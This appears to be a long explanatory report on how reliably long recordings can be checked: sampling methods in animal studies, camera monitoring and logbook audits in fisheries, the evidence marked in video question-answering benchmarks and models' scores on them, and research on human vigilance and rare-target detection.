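Sampling does little to check a claim about two particular events. If someone locks the door once and sets the alarm once, each within a single minute, a random hour of footage includes both moments about 1 per cent of the time. Researchers who need sequences therefore record continuously. *New approaches to selecting a scan-sampling method for chicken behavioral observations*, a study of how to sample video of poultry, lists true start and stop times and the sequence of behaviours among the things that only continuous observation preserves.

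A viewer can check a claim about a habit by sampling. For example, "Staff lock the door before they set the alarm", said of 300 evenings, is a claim about how often one order occurs. If 50 randomly chosen evenings all show that order, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the share of exceptions. The viewer still has to establish the order fully on each of those 50 evenings, so sampling reduces the work only by leaving out the other 250.

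### Clustered events and stratified samples

One unbroken hour can be a much poorer sample than 60 scattered minutes, though viewers usually find it easier to watch. Suppose people enter the cage 60 times, all during a one-hour stocktake. A viewer who watches 60 scattered minutes will see at least one visit 99.9 per cent of the time. A viewer who picks one of the ten clock hours at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking the stocktake. Clustering also makes estimated counts unreliable. If all fourteen lorries arrive in one hour, a viewer who watches one random clock hour and multiplies by ten will report zero nine times out of ten and 140 one time in ten.

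Stratified sampling divides the recording into parts, called strata, and samples each part separately. Taking 40 instants from every hour, instead of 400 from anywhere, ensures that the sample covers the whole day. In the extreme case where the door is open throughout two of the hours and shut throughout the other eight, the stratified sample gives the two-hour total exactly, while the simple random sample still has a margin of error of 24 minutes.

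The viewer can also watch more of the strata where the event is likely. Suppose a visit to the cage has a 90 per cent chance of falling within two busy delivery hours. Watching 50 random minutes of those two hours and 10 of the other eight catches a single one-minute visit 38 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent without strata. The gain depends on guessing correctly when visits happen. If the visitor waits for a quiet hour, the chance drops to 2 per cent. For counts and durations, the viewer also has to scale up each stratum separately, or the busy hours will inflate the total.

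### Time sampling in studies of animal behaviour

People who study animals have compared observation methods for decades, because hours of observation contain more behaviour than anyone can write down. Brereton, Tuke and Fernandez (2022), in *A simulated comparison of behavioural observation sampling methods*, trace the standard classification to a 1974 review by Altmann. In continuous recording, the observer notes every occurrence of a behaviour and how long it lasts. In momentary sampling, the observer notes what the animal is doing at set instants, such as every 15 seconds. In interval sampling, the observer notes only whether the behaviour occurred at any point in each interval.

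On a recording, only momentary sampling saves viewing time. An observer who uses interval sampling writes less down but still has to watch each interval to the end before recording that the event did not occur. If it occurred in none of the intervals, the observer has confirmed an absence claim, which momentary sampling cannot do for a brief event.

Brereton and colleagues simulated hours of behaviour by computer and then sampled them. *Simulation Theory Applied to Direct Systematic Observation* notes that simulation gives the researcher the true durations and keeps observers' mistakes out of the comparison. In one set of simulations, a state occurred once in every ten minutes and lasted 3, 30 or 300 seconds. The table gives the errors, in percentage points of the hour, for a sampling interval of 500 seconds. The last column gives the range that contained 95 per cent of the errors over 100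 simulated hours.

| True share of the hour | Interval sampling, average error | Momentary sampling, average error | Momentary sampling, range of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +42.6 | −7.5 | −25 to +12.5 |
| 5% | +65.9 | −1.5 | −5 to +20 |
| 0.5% | +68.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 to +12 |

Interval sampling made a state that filled 5 per cent of the hour look as if it filled 71 per cent, because half a minute of the state was enough to mark more than eight minutes as positive. Momentary sampling was close to the truth on average, but its individual results were poor. An interval of 500 seconds allows only eight looks in an hour, so each sighting adds 12.5 percentage points, and the estimate for the briefest state was usually 0 or 12.5 per cent. With a look every five seconds, the errors for that state stayed within 0.3 points.

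Brereton and colleagues conclude that momentary sampling suits even rare, brief events if researchers collect a lot of data. That holds for estimating the share of time an event takes up over many hours, but not for finding out whether the event occurs in a single recording. Brereton and colleagues concede that momentary sampling may have a minimal chance of recording a courtship display that occurs a handful of times a year.

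They also simulated one-second events at different frequencies, but measured those errors as shares of time too, so we can learn little about counts from their results. One case shows why interval records can't supply a count. When the event happened once every three seconds, or 1,200 times an hour, every interval contained at least one occurrence. For the same 1,200 events, the observer would have made 720 positive marks with five-second intervals and eight with 500-second intervals.

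Studies of real animals mostly agree on durations, including *A methodological approach to compare continuous and instantaneous sampling*, which covers dairy cows in the first hours with their calves. Sampling every 30 seconds closely matched the continuous record for posture, position and nearly every behaviour, but the match worsened for most behaviours as the intervals grew. Nursing happened once, and sampling caught it at 30-second intervals but missed it at every longer one. Restlessness appeared only in the continuous record.

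By contrast, *Comparing behavioural sampling methods in shelter dogs* reports that looking every 15, 30 or 60 seconds gave durations 63 to 95 per cent below those from continuous recording. A likely cause is the way the sampled looks were converted into durations. If each sighting counts as a moment rather than as its share of the whole observation period, every total will be far too small. Missed brief behaviours are unlikely to explain the gap, because evenly spaced looks don't systematically miss long states. Yet at 15 seconds, the duration of inactive lying, which would be expected to last, was 87 per cent too low, compared with 63 per cent for lip licking.

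Some researchers choose a method for each behaviour. In *Stocking density in intensive housing and the implications for beef cattle behavior*, cameras recorded pens of steers for ten days. On four of those days, one observer used hourly still images to record whether the animals were standing or lying. Five timepoints a day were left out because people had disturbed the animals. Another observer watched the video continuously for aggressive encounters. Hourly stills are enough to estimate how much of the day cattle spend lying down, but they would miss almost all aggressive encounters.

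### Cameras on fishing vessels

Fisheries regulators routinely check claims about long recordings. In a logbook, a skipper records how much of each species the crew kept and threw back, and implies that the boat caught no dolphins or albatrosses beyond those listed. Observers on board used to be the main check on these claims, but they are expensive and cover few trips. *Casting a wider net* (Allen, 2026) reports that scientists in Belgium sample 1.5 per cent of fishing trips. Cameras can cover every trip, but people have to watch the footage, which a marine biologist told Allen still takes enormous amounts of time.

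In *How much is enough?*, Pierre, Dunn and colleagues (2022) describe how programmes that record fishing on video review their footage. Reviewers can watch all of it, called a census, or only a sample. The programme can then extrapolate from the sample or use it to audit the logbook. Either way, best practice is to record all fishing, because crews may behave differently on trips they know will be monitored. Full recording also lets the programme review more footage if the sample turns up something worrying.

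A project on the US West Coast reviewed all the footage from 519 fishing trips between 2015 and 2020. *Electronic Monitoring in the West Coast Groundfish Fishery* (Damrosch and Kauer, 2021) reports that reviewers spent about 3,052 hours covering 6,111 hours in which crews sorted their catch. The trips took 1,297 days at sea, so review averaged less than two and a half hours per day at sea. Reviewers saved much of the time by skipping the hours when a boat was only travelling or setting its gear. A human observer cost about $500 a day, including days without fishing. The trawlers' logbooks and the video gave similar weights for discarded fish, differing by less than 3 per cent in 2017 and less than 5 per cent in 2018. Damrosch and Kauer, who worked for the project's partners, consider the cameras comparable to human observers for the discard information that the rules required.

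Other programmes review only a sample of their footage. In Alaska's fixed-gear fishery, which uses hooks and pots, reviewers watched half of the hauls in 2017 and later cut this to a third to save time and money. If a selected trip has only one or two hauls, they watch them all. In 2020, an hour of catch handling took between 25 minutes and more than two hours to review, depending on the gear and the target fish. Footage of cod caught on one type of longline took longest, partly because the catch was varied and the camera had a poor view at night.

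A lower review rate doesn't reduce the cost in proportion, because someone first has to go through the recordings to find the trips and hauls to sample from, and that step costs the same however few hauls the reviewers then watch. The following figures from Pierre and colleagues are only roughly comparable, because programmes differ in what they count as review.

| Fishery | What reviewers watch | Review as a share of programme cost |
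|---|---|---|
| Ghana, purse seine (pilot) | everything | 2.5% |
| US Pacific coast, groundfish trawl | everything | 39% on average in 2015–21, 18% in 2022, including reporting and storage |
| Alaska, fixed gear | a third of hauls for most gear, all for string pots | 17.5% |
| Hawaii, longline | a quarter of sets | 31% (estimate) |
| US East Coast, longline | a 10% baseline | 16% |
| British Columbia, hook and line | a 10% audit | 34% |

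The cost of review depends at least as much on what reviewers have to record as on how much they watch. For a day's footage from a purse seiner, a boat that encircles whole schools of fish with a net, screening for fishing activity costs three units, checking for sharks, rays and turtles costs four, and describing the catch in full costs fifteen.

When a rule forbids throwing fish back, the reviewer has to check an absence claim. In a pilot scheme in the US Northeast, boats had to bring every fish of nine groundfish species ashore, where monitors counted them, and reviewers watched footage of every trip for illegal discards. *Maximized Retention Electronic Monitoring in the Northeast Multispecies Groundfish Fishery* (Tokunaga, Mazzocco and Moore, 2022) also modelled the cost of reviewing half of the trips, in line with draft requirements for 2022. At that rate, a boat that discarded fish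 on a single trip would have an even chance of escaping notice, but a boat that did so on ten trips would almost certainly have at least one of them reviewed.

### Rare species

The amount of footage that must be reviewed rises steeply as a species becomes rarer. Pierre and colleagues simulated how much reviewers would have to watch to estimate catches in the western and central Pacific to a given coefficient of variation. A set is one deployment of the fishing gear. The stratified figures come from dividing the ocean into large rectangles and sampling each separately.

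| Catch on longlines | Share of sets with a catch | Review for a coefficient of 0.3 | The same, stratified | Review for a coefficient of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellowfin tuna | all | 8% | about 1% | 26% |
| Porbeagle shark | 20–60% | 9–12% | 3–4% | 38–90% |
| Seabirds, all species | 5% | about 99% | 18% | about 99% |
| Black-footed albatross | 1% | about 99% | 91% | about 99% |

Every reviewed set adds information about yellowfin tuna, and stratifying the sample accounts for much of the variation between parts of the ocean. Nearly all the information about albatross captures comes from the one set in a hundred that caught one, so an estimate can be badly wrong if the sample misses a few of those sets. Stratification helps little when rare captures are spread over a wide area, because nobody knows which strata to sample more heavily.

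The simulations relied on catch data averaged over large areas and on published estimates of how often sets catch nothing, and Pierre and colleagues warn that these assumptions strongly affect the rates. Some results also changed between runs. For marine mammals in the purse seine fishery, the stratified rate was 51 per cent with 1,000 simulations and 30 per cent with 10,000. The steep rise for rare species is more dependable than any single percentage because it follows from how few captures there are to find. Outside the strata that get extra attention, Pierre and colleagues recommend reviewing a random 5 per cent of the footage to have some chance of finding new problems.

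New Zealand has used a similar floor. *Fears for NZ dolphins as commercial fishing vessels going unmonitored* (1News, 2024) reports that reviewers watched at least 5 per cent of each vessel's footage and had by then fully reviewed 1,700 of more than 5,500 fishing events, or about 31 per cent. The article quotes the view that the chances of seeing something are "quite high" because the selection is random and blind. A random 5 per cent sample gives a 5 per cent chance of seeing a single capture, and about a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one of ten captures in different events. Even at the overall rate of 31 per cent, reviewers would miss a single capture more often than they caught it.

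Keeping the selection secret may matter more for how skippers behave than for what reviewers find. A skipper who can't tell which hauls someone will watch takes a risk by leaving any of them out of the reports. A ministry briefing to its minister said that fishers were already reporting substantially more discards and captures of protected species as the cameras arrived (Ministry for Primary Industries, 2024). A year later, the Otago Daily Times' *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase* described a sixfold rise in reports of accidentally caught dolphins. Neither source separates better reporting from changes in fishing, but a sixfold rise is hard to explain by more dolphins in the nets.

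### Auditing the logbook

An audit uses the sample to test somebody else's complete record. Reviewers compare a random selection of hauls with the logbook, and if the differences stay within limits set in advance, the regulator accepts the logbook for all hauls, including those nobody has watched. If the differences are too large, reviewers watch more, and some programmes charge the skipper for the extra review. In British Columbia, a 10 per cent audit was enough when combined with other checks, such as having monitors inspect the catch at the dock.

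Auditing a logbook this way avoids one weakness of sampling, because the total comes from a record of every haul instead of being scaled up from a few sightings. The sample only has to measure how reliable the record is. If 100 random hauls match the logbook, then by the rule of three, up to about 3 per cent of the remaining entries could still be wrong. For a fleet that makes 5,000 hauls, that is about 150 hauls, so the audit supports the logbook's total as an approximation but doesn't prove its exact figures.

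The approach fails where the logbooks are poor. On 15 longliners in the western Pacific, cameras and human observers recorded discarded tuna, billfish and turtles that almost never appeared in the logbooks. Pierre and colleagues conclude that reporting there would have to improve greatly before an audit could work, and that until then the footage has to serve as the record.

Observers on New Zealand's longline fleet watched 13 per cent of the hooks in 2018 and 3 per cent in 2023. They recorded five times as many seabirds per thousand hooks as fishers reported across the fleet in 2018, and about twice as many in 2023, so the logbooks probably missed many captures. The entire fleet has carried cameras since January 2024, which has brought monitoring close to an audit. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Annual Report to the Commission Part 1* (2026) describes selecting footage for review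 at random, at higher rates where protected species are more at risk. *The value add of cameras*, an article by the industry body Seafood New Zealand, reports that about 27 per cent of the footage from all the country's fishing cameras between July 2024 and June 2025 was reviewed.

The ministry reports that cameras monitored 92 per cent of the longline hooks in 2025, meaning that they recorded those hooks, but reviewers watched only a sample of the footage. Fishers had also reported 97 per cent of the protected-species captures that reviewers found. Because the reviewers selected footage at random, that rate can be used to estimate the share reported in the unwatched footage. If the same rate held for seabirds, the 184 birds that fishers reported in 2025 would correspond to about 190 on the recordings. Finding the few unreported birds would require reviewing the rest of the year's footage.

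## How much evidence annotated datasets record for each claim

Many researchers who write test questions about video mark the footage that supports each answer. Their annotations show how long certificates are in real recordings. They give less information about the footage outside the marked clips, which absence claims and exact counts also depend on.

### How long the marked evidence is

Mangalam and colleagues measured the temporal certificates of 100 questions from EgoSchema. Each question comes with five possible answers and a three-minute clip of everyday activity, filmed with a wearable camera. A typical question asks what the wearer is doing overall, so the viewer has to see much of the activity. The median certificate lasted about 100 seconds, and certificates in the other datasets they measured were less than a fifth as long.

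The length of a certificate depends only weakly on the length of the video. Mangalam and colleagues cite MAD, a dataset in which a model has to find the moment in a film that matches a sentence. The films average 110 minutes and the moments 4.1 seconds, so a viewer with the right timestamp needs to watch about 1/1,600 of the film. The certificate's length does not include the time spent finding that moment, which may be an hour for a viewer without the timestamp.

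Published certificates can also be short because viewers may rely on any rule that holds throughout a dataset, such as the single label per clip in Kinetics-400. In datasets for locating when an action happens, another common rule is that the action fills one unbroken stretch of the video, so the viewer needn't look for a second occurrence. A rater with a new recording of the loading bay has no such guarantee and may need to watch far more.

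EgoSchema's clips are short, and its questions rarely ask for a number. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (Tsuchiya, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) presents EC-Bench, which has 152 videos of more than 30 minutes each, including sports, documentaries, news and cartoons. Of its 1,699 questions, 858 ask for a list, such as the instruments the participants play, and 841 ask for a number, such as how many yellow cards the referee shows in an entire match. The average question has 3.48 marked stretches of evidence. The median length of the evidence is about 17 seconds, and on average 13.72 minutes separate the first stretch from the last.

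VES-Bench, from *TRACE* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026), has similar questions about shorter videos. It contains 600 multiple-choice questions about 348 videos. Half ask for the order of several events, and half ask how many times an event happens.

| Dataset | Length of video | Evidence for a typical question |
|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 3 minutes | about 100 seconds |
| VES-Bench | 7.2 minutes on average | 3.4 stretches of 16.2 seconds, about 55 seconds in all |
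| EC-Bench | about 57 minutes on average | 3.5 stretches of about 17 seconds, roughly a minute in all |
| MAD | 110 minutes on average | one stretch of 4.1 seconds |

The total for EC-Bench is only a rough estimate, because it multiplies an average number of stretches by a median length. Even so, EC-Bench videos are about eight times as long as VES-Bench videos but have about the same length of marked evidence. The footage with no marked evidence is about six minutes long in VES-Bench and about 56 minutes long in EC-Bench.

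### What the marked clips prove

If annotators mark five clips for the question about yellow cards, the clips prove only that there were at least five cards. How far we can trust a count of exactly five depends on how well the annotators searched the rest of the match. Someone who later checks only those clips can find one that was marked by mistake, but can't find a card the annotators missed.

Tsuchiya and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the questions, answers and timestamps. Fourteen annotators from a professional company then checked the drafts and found that 60.9 per cent needed correction. The errors included wrong totals, missing items and double counts, but also redundant questions and clips with the wrong start or end, so the share of drafts with a wrong answer was probably below 60.9 per cent. A second annotator checked every item, which would have caught some missed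 occurrences, but two people who start from the same list of timestamps may well overlook the same event.

The right answer also depends on the annotators' rule for what counts as one occurrence. For a question such as how many times a programme's logo appears with palm trees behind it, annotators following the guidelines count appearances within five seconds of each other as one.

Liu and colleagues tested whether each marked clip is necessary. A human annotator and an AI model each tried to answer every question from the marked clips, leaving out one clip at a time. A question passed only if both judged that no incomplete set of clips singled out the right option. About 120 of the 820 questions that reached this test failed it. The human and the model agreed in 91.3 per cent of cases.

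This test works well for claims about order. In one question, a frightened hunter appears at 70 seconds, a young woman opens an attic window at 118 seconds and two frogs appear at 592 seconds. The three clips total about 19 seconds, spread over nearly nine minutes. A viewer who sees all three can determine the order, provided each scene occurs only once, but a viewer who doesn't see the frog clip can't tell where that scene belongs.

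For counts, the test shows that each clip is needed but not that the clips are enough. Suppose a question asks how many unloadings took place at the loading bay and offers 12, 13, 14 and 15 as answers. A viewer who has seen thirteen can rule out only 12. A fourteenth clip rules out 13 but not 15, so the viewer can choose 14 only by assuming that the annotators found every unloading. Liu and colleagues require the evidence for a count to include every occurrence in the video. They describe annotators opening the video at intervals a model had proposed, adjusting the boundaries and rejecting questions whose intervals didn't show the event, but they don't describe a separate search for occurrences the model had missed.

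A multiple-choice question can let a viewer check an absence claim without watching the whole video. *HERBench* (Ben-Ami, Serussi and colleagues, 2025) has 26,806 questions with five options each, about 336 videos that average six and a half minutes. Some of them ask which of five actions did not occur. Exactly one option is correct, so a viewer who sees four of the actions in short clips can infer that the fifth never happened. A standalone claim such as "Nobody enters the storage cage" can't be checked this way because it has no alternatives to eliminate.

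Ben-Ami and colleagues still had to know that the fifth action never occurred. They got this from logs in which people had already described and verified the events in the recording, and they used the same logs to answer questions such as how often someone closes a tap. Such a log makes counts and absences quick to look up, but someone first has to go through the whole recording to write it.

### How many frames a model needs

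Certificates describe what a human viewer needs to see. Ben-Ami and colleagues define a related measure for models, the minimum required frame set. A program ranks a video's frames by relevance to the question, and the measure is the smallest number of top-ranked frames, up to 16, that a given model needs to answer correctly. The measure excludes questions that the model answers correctly without any frames, and it is undefined for questions that the model still gets wrong with 16.

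Using the model Qwen2.5-VL, Ben-Ami and colleagues found an average of 5.49 frames for HERBench, the highest of the ten datasets they compared. They also tested two groups of six people. One group could watch and navigate the full video freely. The other saw only a mix of frames that contained the evidence and frames that did not. The table gives the results for the tasks closest to absence, order, count and duration claims.

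| Kind of claim | Task | Frames the model needed | People with the full video | People with selected frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | which action never occurs | 6.77 | 84.2% | 92.8% |
| Absence | which object the camera wearer never handles | 5.14 | 87.5% | 96.3% |
| Order | put four shots in order | 9.05 | 91.7% | 93.8% |
| Order | put five actions in order | 6.00 | 86.7% | 95.8% |
| Count | how often an action occurs | 5.26 | 84.2% | 97.7% |
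| Count | how many people enter through one edge of the picture | 3.11 | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Duration | compare how long people stay in view | 4.30 | 88.3% | 97.0% |

In these tasks the model can eliminate the other options or guess, so the frame counts don't show that an absence claim takes about six frames to confirm. With 16 evenly spaced frames, a small version of Qwen2.5-VL answered 20.3 per cent of the action-counting questions correctly, about what random guessing among five options would give (20 per cent). The measure covers only questions that the model eventually gets right, so many of the frame sets behind the average of 5.26 frames probably come from lucky guesses.

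The human results are more informative about the effort of checking. People who had to find the occurrences of an action themselves counted them correctly 84.2 per cent of the time, compared with 97.7 per cent for people who were given the relevant frames. This suggests that most errors came from searching and keeping track, since both groups had to recognise the action. The selected frames also helped by letting viewers assume that nothing outside them mattered. The comparison is rough, because the group with the full video answered only 20 questions per task, while the other group answered 2,160 questions in all.

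Selected frames made almost no difference when people counted how many others entered the picture. Tracking software had supplied the counts for this task, so Ben-Ami and colleagues offered ranges as answers, such as 4 to 13, to keep small tracking errors from making the marked answer wrong. A wide range is also easier to confirm than an exact number, because the viewer can miss a person or two and still choose correctly.

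### People and models on the same questions

Even when people could watch the entire video, they disagreed with EC-Bench's reference count on about one counting question in six. Tsuchiya and colleagues gave evaluators 117 of the benchmark's questions, split evenly between its two types, and the evaluators gave the exact reference number for 82.97 per cent of the counting questions. That figure has a margin of error of around ten percentage points either way, because there were only about 58 counting questions. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the reference and not in the evaluators' counts.

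The 22 models did far worse. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the exact number for 23.74 per cent of the counting questions. For lists, Tsuchiya and colleagues used a score that falls when an answer omits an item or includes one that doesn't belong. People scored 78.57 per cent and the best model, GPT-5, scored 29.98 per cent.

These scores understate what the models could have done with more of the video. Most received 128 evenly spaced frames and a transcript of the speech. For a video of median length, 47 minutes, that is one frame every 22 seconds, so a 17-second stretch of evidence can fall between two frames. None of the models was newer than 2025. More frames helped Gemini 2.5 Flash up to a point, then its accuracy fell, so missing footage was not the only problem. Accuracy on counts also dropped sharply as the number of separate stretches of evidence grew. For example, GPT-4o reported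 3 people trapped in capsules when there were 87, and 5 appearances of AI-generated content when there were 26.

Tsuchiya and colleagues also asked the models to give timestamps for their evidence. Accurate timestamps would help a rater. They compared the period from a model's first timestamp to its last with the corresponding period in the annotations, and divided the overlap by the total time the two periods covered. A perfect match scores 1. The best model averaged 0.16, and most of the openly available models scored close to zero. The measure is crude, because a model can raise its score by naming one very long interval, or score much lower by missing only the last occurrence. But with scores this low, a rater who checked only the times the models gave would often have missed part of the evidence.

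Asking models for a list before the total improved their counts slightly. GPT-4o's score rose from 19.97 to 21.20 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 20.54 to 22.19 per cent. The rater can also check each item on the list as a separate existence claim.

A model may answer correctly without having received the evidence. Liu and colleagues logged every frame a model received before it answered, then checked whether each marked stretch contained at least two of those frames. They gave Gemini 3 Flash varying numbers of evenly spaced frames.

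| Frames | Correct answers | Correct answers with every stretch covered | Correct on order | Correct on counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 43.8% | 15.5% | 49.7% | 38.0% |
| 128 | 57.5% | 40.2% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| 256 | 56.7% | 53.3% | 74.3% | 39.0% |

With 64 frames, nearly two-thirds of the correct answers came without full coverage of the evidence. Some were presumably guesses, since each question has only four options. Adding frames improved results on order a lot but almost not at all on counts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to difficulty recognising the events, which extra frames don't remove. TRACE, their method for searching a video in rounds, reached 82.0 per cent on order with about 99 frames per question but only 45.0 per cent on counts.

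They then tested whether the model's answers depended on the marked stretches. For 304 questions that TRACE had answered correctly with full coverage, they replaced the frames from one marked stretch with nearby frames that contained no evidence. This changed the answer in 78.0 per cent of cases, compared with 6.9 per cent when they replaced the same number of frames from an unmarked part of the video. The marked stretches therefore contain most of the information that the model used. The experiment can't reveal an occurrence that the annotators failed to mark, because the reference answer would omit it too.

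People can also choose a correct answer without seeing a complete certificate. Mangalam and colleagues gave people less than a minute for each EgoSchema question, including the time to read the five options, and they answered 67.0 per cent correctly. With three minutes they answered 68.0 per cent correctly, and with unlimited time 75.0 per cent. The median certificate is 100 seconds long, so many people with less than a minute can't have seen the whole certificate at normal speed. They could compare the options and choose the most plausible one. A rater judging whether a single answer is true has no alternatives to compare it with, and may need to see more of the video.

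### When the evidence settles nothing

A viewer may also have to report that the evidence isn't enough to decide. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) pairs each of 195 short videos, mostly from Chinese social media, with a claim that the evidence supports, refutes or leaves undecided. The claims concern the world outside the video. For example, a claim may give the wrong city and year for a video of a real flood. The footage confirms the flood, but only an outside source can establish where and when it happened.

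Chen and colleagues broke the evidence into an average of 28.3 pieces of text per video, including descriptions of still frames, parts of the transcript and web search results. Three graduate students saw the claim, the correct verdict and all the pieces. Each chose a compact set they considered sufficient for the verdict, and the reference set kept every piece that at least two of them chose. These sets are only loosely comparable to temporal certificates, because they are measured by number of texts rather than length of footage. The students also had less to work out than a rater would, because they already knew the verdict.

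Combining the students' choices piece by piece can produce a set of evidence that isn't sufficient. Suppose a claim needs one piece of evidence for the place and another for the date. If all three students choose the same piece for the place but different pieces for the date, the reference set contains evidence for the place but none for the date, even though each student's own set was sufficient.

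The correct verdict for 59 of the 195 claims was "insufficient", meaning that nothing in the pool settles the claim. This is an absence claim, so a person has to read every piece of evidence in the pool to confirm it.

Chen and colleagues also tested an automated method in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scores all the pieces of evidence for relevance and the method keeps at most ten. It adds these one by one until the evidence seems sufficient, and returns "insufficient" if it runs out. It used 4.5 pieces on average and scored 0.510 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weighs the three verdicts equally. With nearly all the evidence, 27.7 pieces on average, the score was 0.518, a difference that could easily be chance. The method saves a lot of reading with little loss of accuracy, though both scores are low. Its "insufficient" verdicts are based on at most ten pieces, and Chen and colleagues point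 out that a piece of only moderate relevance may supply the missing fact.

### Annotators' time and discarded questions

When Liu and colleagues verified their questions, each annotator spent an average of 13.8 minutes per item checking the intervals and running the test with one stretch left out. Two annotators independently checked each of the 1,024 candidates, which took about 470 hours in total. That is nearly 28 minutes of annotator time per candidate, almost four times the length of the average video. Only 600 questions survived, so verification took about 47 minutes of annotator time for each question in the final dataset.

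A rater's viewing time may differ from these minutes. A rater doesn't need to test whether each clip is necessary, which shortens the job. But the annotators started from intervals that a model had proposed, while a rater may have to search from the beginning. Liu and colleagues also give one combined average for order and count questions, so it's unclear whether counts took longer to verify.

Dataset builders can also discard questions they don't want. EgoSchema's curators rejected any question with a certificate shorter than 30 seconds, which is one reason the median certificate is as long as 100 seconds. They also rejected questions that began "How many times", which their instructions described as boring, so the median is almost no guide to counting questions. Only about a fifth to a quarter of the candidate questions passed the first round of review.

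Other teams removed questions because people couldn't agree on the answer. Tsuchiya and colleagues dropped every item that remained ambiguous after the second annotator's check. In HERBench, people who had just seen the reference answer flagged 118 of 2,160 questions, 58 of them as ambiguous, and Ben-Ami and colleagues corrected or removed all 118. Dropping ambiguous questions makes the datasets better tests of models, but it also removes some of the cases that take a person longest to judge. A rater checking a model's answer has to decide even doubtful questions, such as whether the driver with the parcel entered the storage cage.

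## How reliably people find events in long recordings

Watching all ten hours of the loading bay recording confirms that nobody entered the storage cage only if the viewer would have noticed someone entering. People often miss events in plain view, and they miss more when they have been watching for a long time and when the event is rare. Both conditions usually apply to a person checking an absence claim.

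### Detection over time

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). In the laboratory test named after him, people watch a clock-like dial and report when the hand takes a double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. People report fewer targets as a watch goes on, and Mackworth found a robust decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also reduced it markedly.

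According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline in detection typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. It is larger when signals are short and when events follow each other quickly. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15 per cent fall in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. A viewer who watched all ten hours of the loading bay without a break would spend more than nine of them after the first 35 minutes.

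Klein and Feltmate distinguish three possible causes. The watcher may become worse at telling targets from everything else, and so mistake a driver who steps briefly into the cage for a shadow. The watcher may demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, and so see a probable person but not report him. Or the watcher may stop attending for a while and miss the driver altogether. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which cause matters most, and Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation covers every case. However, they describe good support for one explanation of why watchers grow more reluctant to report targets. In an analysis of 30 published studies, watchers seemed to start out expecting too many targets and to report fewer as they learned how rare the targets were.

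Most of these experiments used simple lights, sounds or dials. Sharpe and Smith (2024), in *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, used a moving scene that looks more like surveillance footage. They showed 108 working lifeguards an hour-long computer simulation of a pool with 32 swimmers, projected on a large screen. Every five minutes one swimmer sank over 30 seconds, for a total of 11 drownings. Lifeguards with more than 100 months of experience detected 27 percentage points more of the drownings than those with intermediate experience, and 44 points more than novices with a year or less. Detection had declined significantly by the second drowning, at ten minutes, in the intermediate group and by the seventh, at 35 minutes, in the experienced group. None of the 41 novices detected any drownings from the sixth onwards.

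Part of this decline may have occurred because the later drownings were harder to see, since every lifeguard saw the same drownings in the same places and order. Sharpe and Smith also didn't record false alarms, so we can't tell whether lifeguards stopped noticing drownings or became more reluctant to respond. Either way, many lifeguards missed a swimmer going under for half a minute, and a visit to the storage cage may be much shorter than that.

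### Rare events

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching still images missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 30 per cent for radiologists and up to 95 per cent for baggage screeners, although these figures come from different tasks.

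*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, with tasks ranging from finding a letter T among Ls to examining medical images and luggage. In each comparison, the target was present in 40 to 60 per cent of trials in one condition and in 1 to 30 per cent in the other. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change measurably. The data did not show a smaller effect for professionals than for novices.

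The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Larger studies found smaller shifts, which may mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the rare targets in the analysis appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of trials, whereas someone who enters the cage once for a minute is visible for only 0.17 per cent of a 600-minute recording. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when the gap between the rates of rare and common targets was larger, so viewers of such a recording might be even more reluctant to report the event, but few experiments have tested rates below 1 per cent.

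Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed five experiments in which drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard that required immediate action. Each experiment had 16 participants except the last, which had 32. In four of the experiments, hazards appeared in half of the clips in one session and in 4 per cent in the other. Drivers missed rare hazards about twice as often as common ones. Song and Wolfe then used danger ratings from 48 other drivers to test whether the effect also held for the most dangerous hazards. In the experiment with full feedback, the miss rate rose by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter, where it still at least doubled.

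These clips test recognition at a glance rather than sustained watching, and drivers expected each one when it began. But the experiments show that people are more likely to miss an event when it is rare, even if it is obvious and important. A person climbing into a locked cage would presumably stand out more than a parcel moved between shelves, but a viewer could miss either.

The effect is larger when people get feedback. When drivers weren't told after each clip whether they had been right, they still changed how dangerous a scene had to look before they reported it, but by less than half as much. Caruso and colleagues found the same pattern across studies. Most feedback confirms that people were right to report nothing, and they seem to learn from this that targets are rare. Raters who check recordings seldom find out which events they missed, so laboratory experiments with constant feedback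 may overstate the effect for them.

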